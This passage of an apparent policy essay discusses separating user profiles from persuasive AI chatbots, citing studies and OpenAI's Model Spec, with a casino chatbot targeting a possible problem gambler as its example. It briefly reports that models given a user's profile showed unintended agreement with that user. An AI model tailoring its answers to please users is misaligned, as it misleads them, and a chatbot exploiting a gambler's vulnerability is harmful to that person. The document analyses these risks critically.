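How much this separation would help depends on the setting. Personal information added very little in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, but it strongly affected how people ranked companies in Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment. The separation might also reduce the unintended agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found when models had a user's profile.

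Existing company rules don't go this far. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says that personalisation should never override the document's more important principles. That restricts what a personalised answer may contain but not which traits the model may use. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require outside developers to follow this part of the document, so a casino that built its chatbot on an OpenAI model would mainly have to comply with OpenAI's general usage policies.

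A strict separation would be difficult to enforce during a conversation. If the woman tells the chatbot that she has lost a lot this month, it can infer that she may have a problem without a stored estimate. The rule would also have to cover the system that decides whom to contact. Otherwise the casino could still use the browsing pattern to pick who gets a generic offer.
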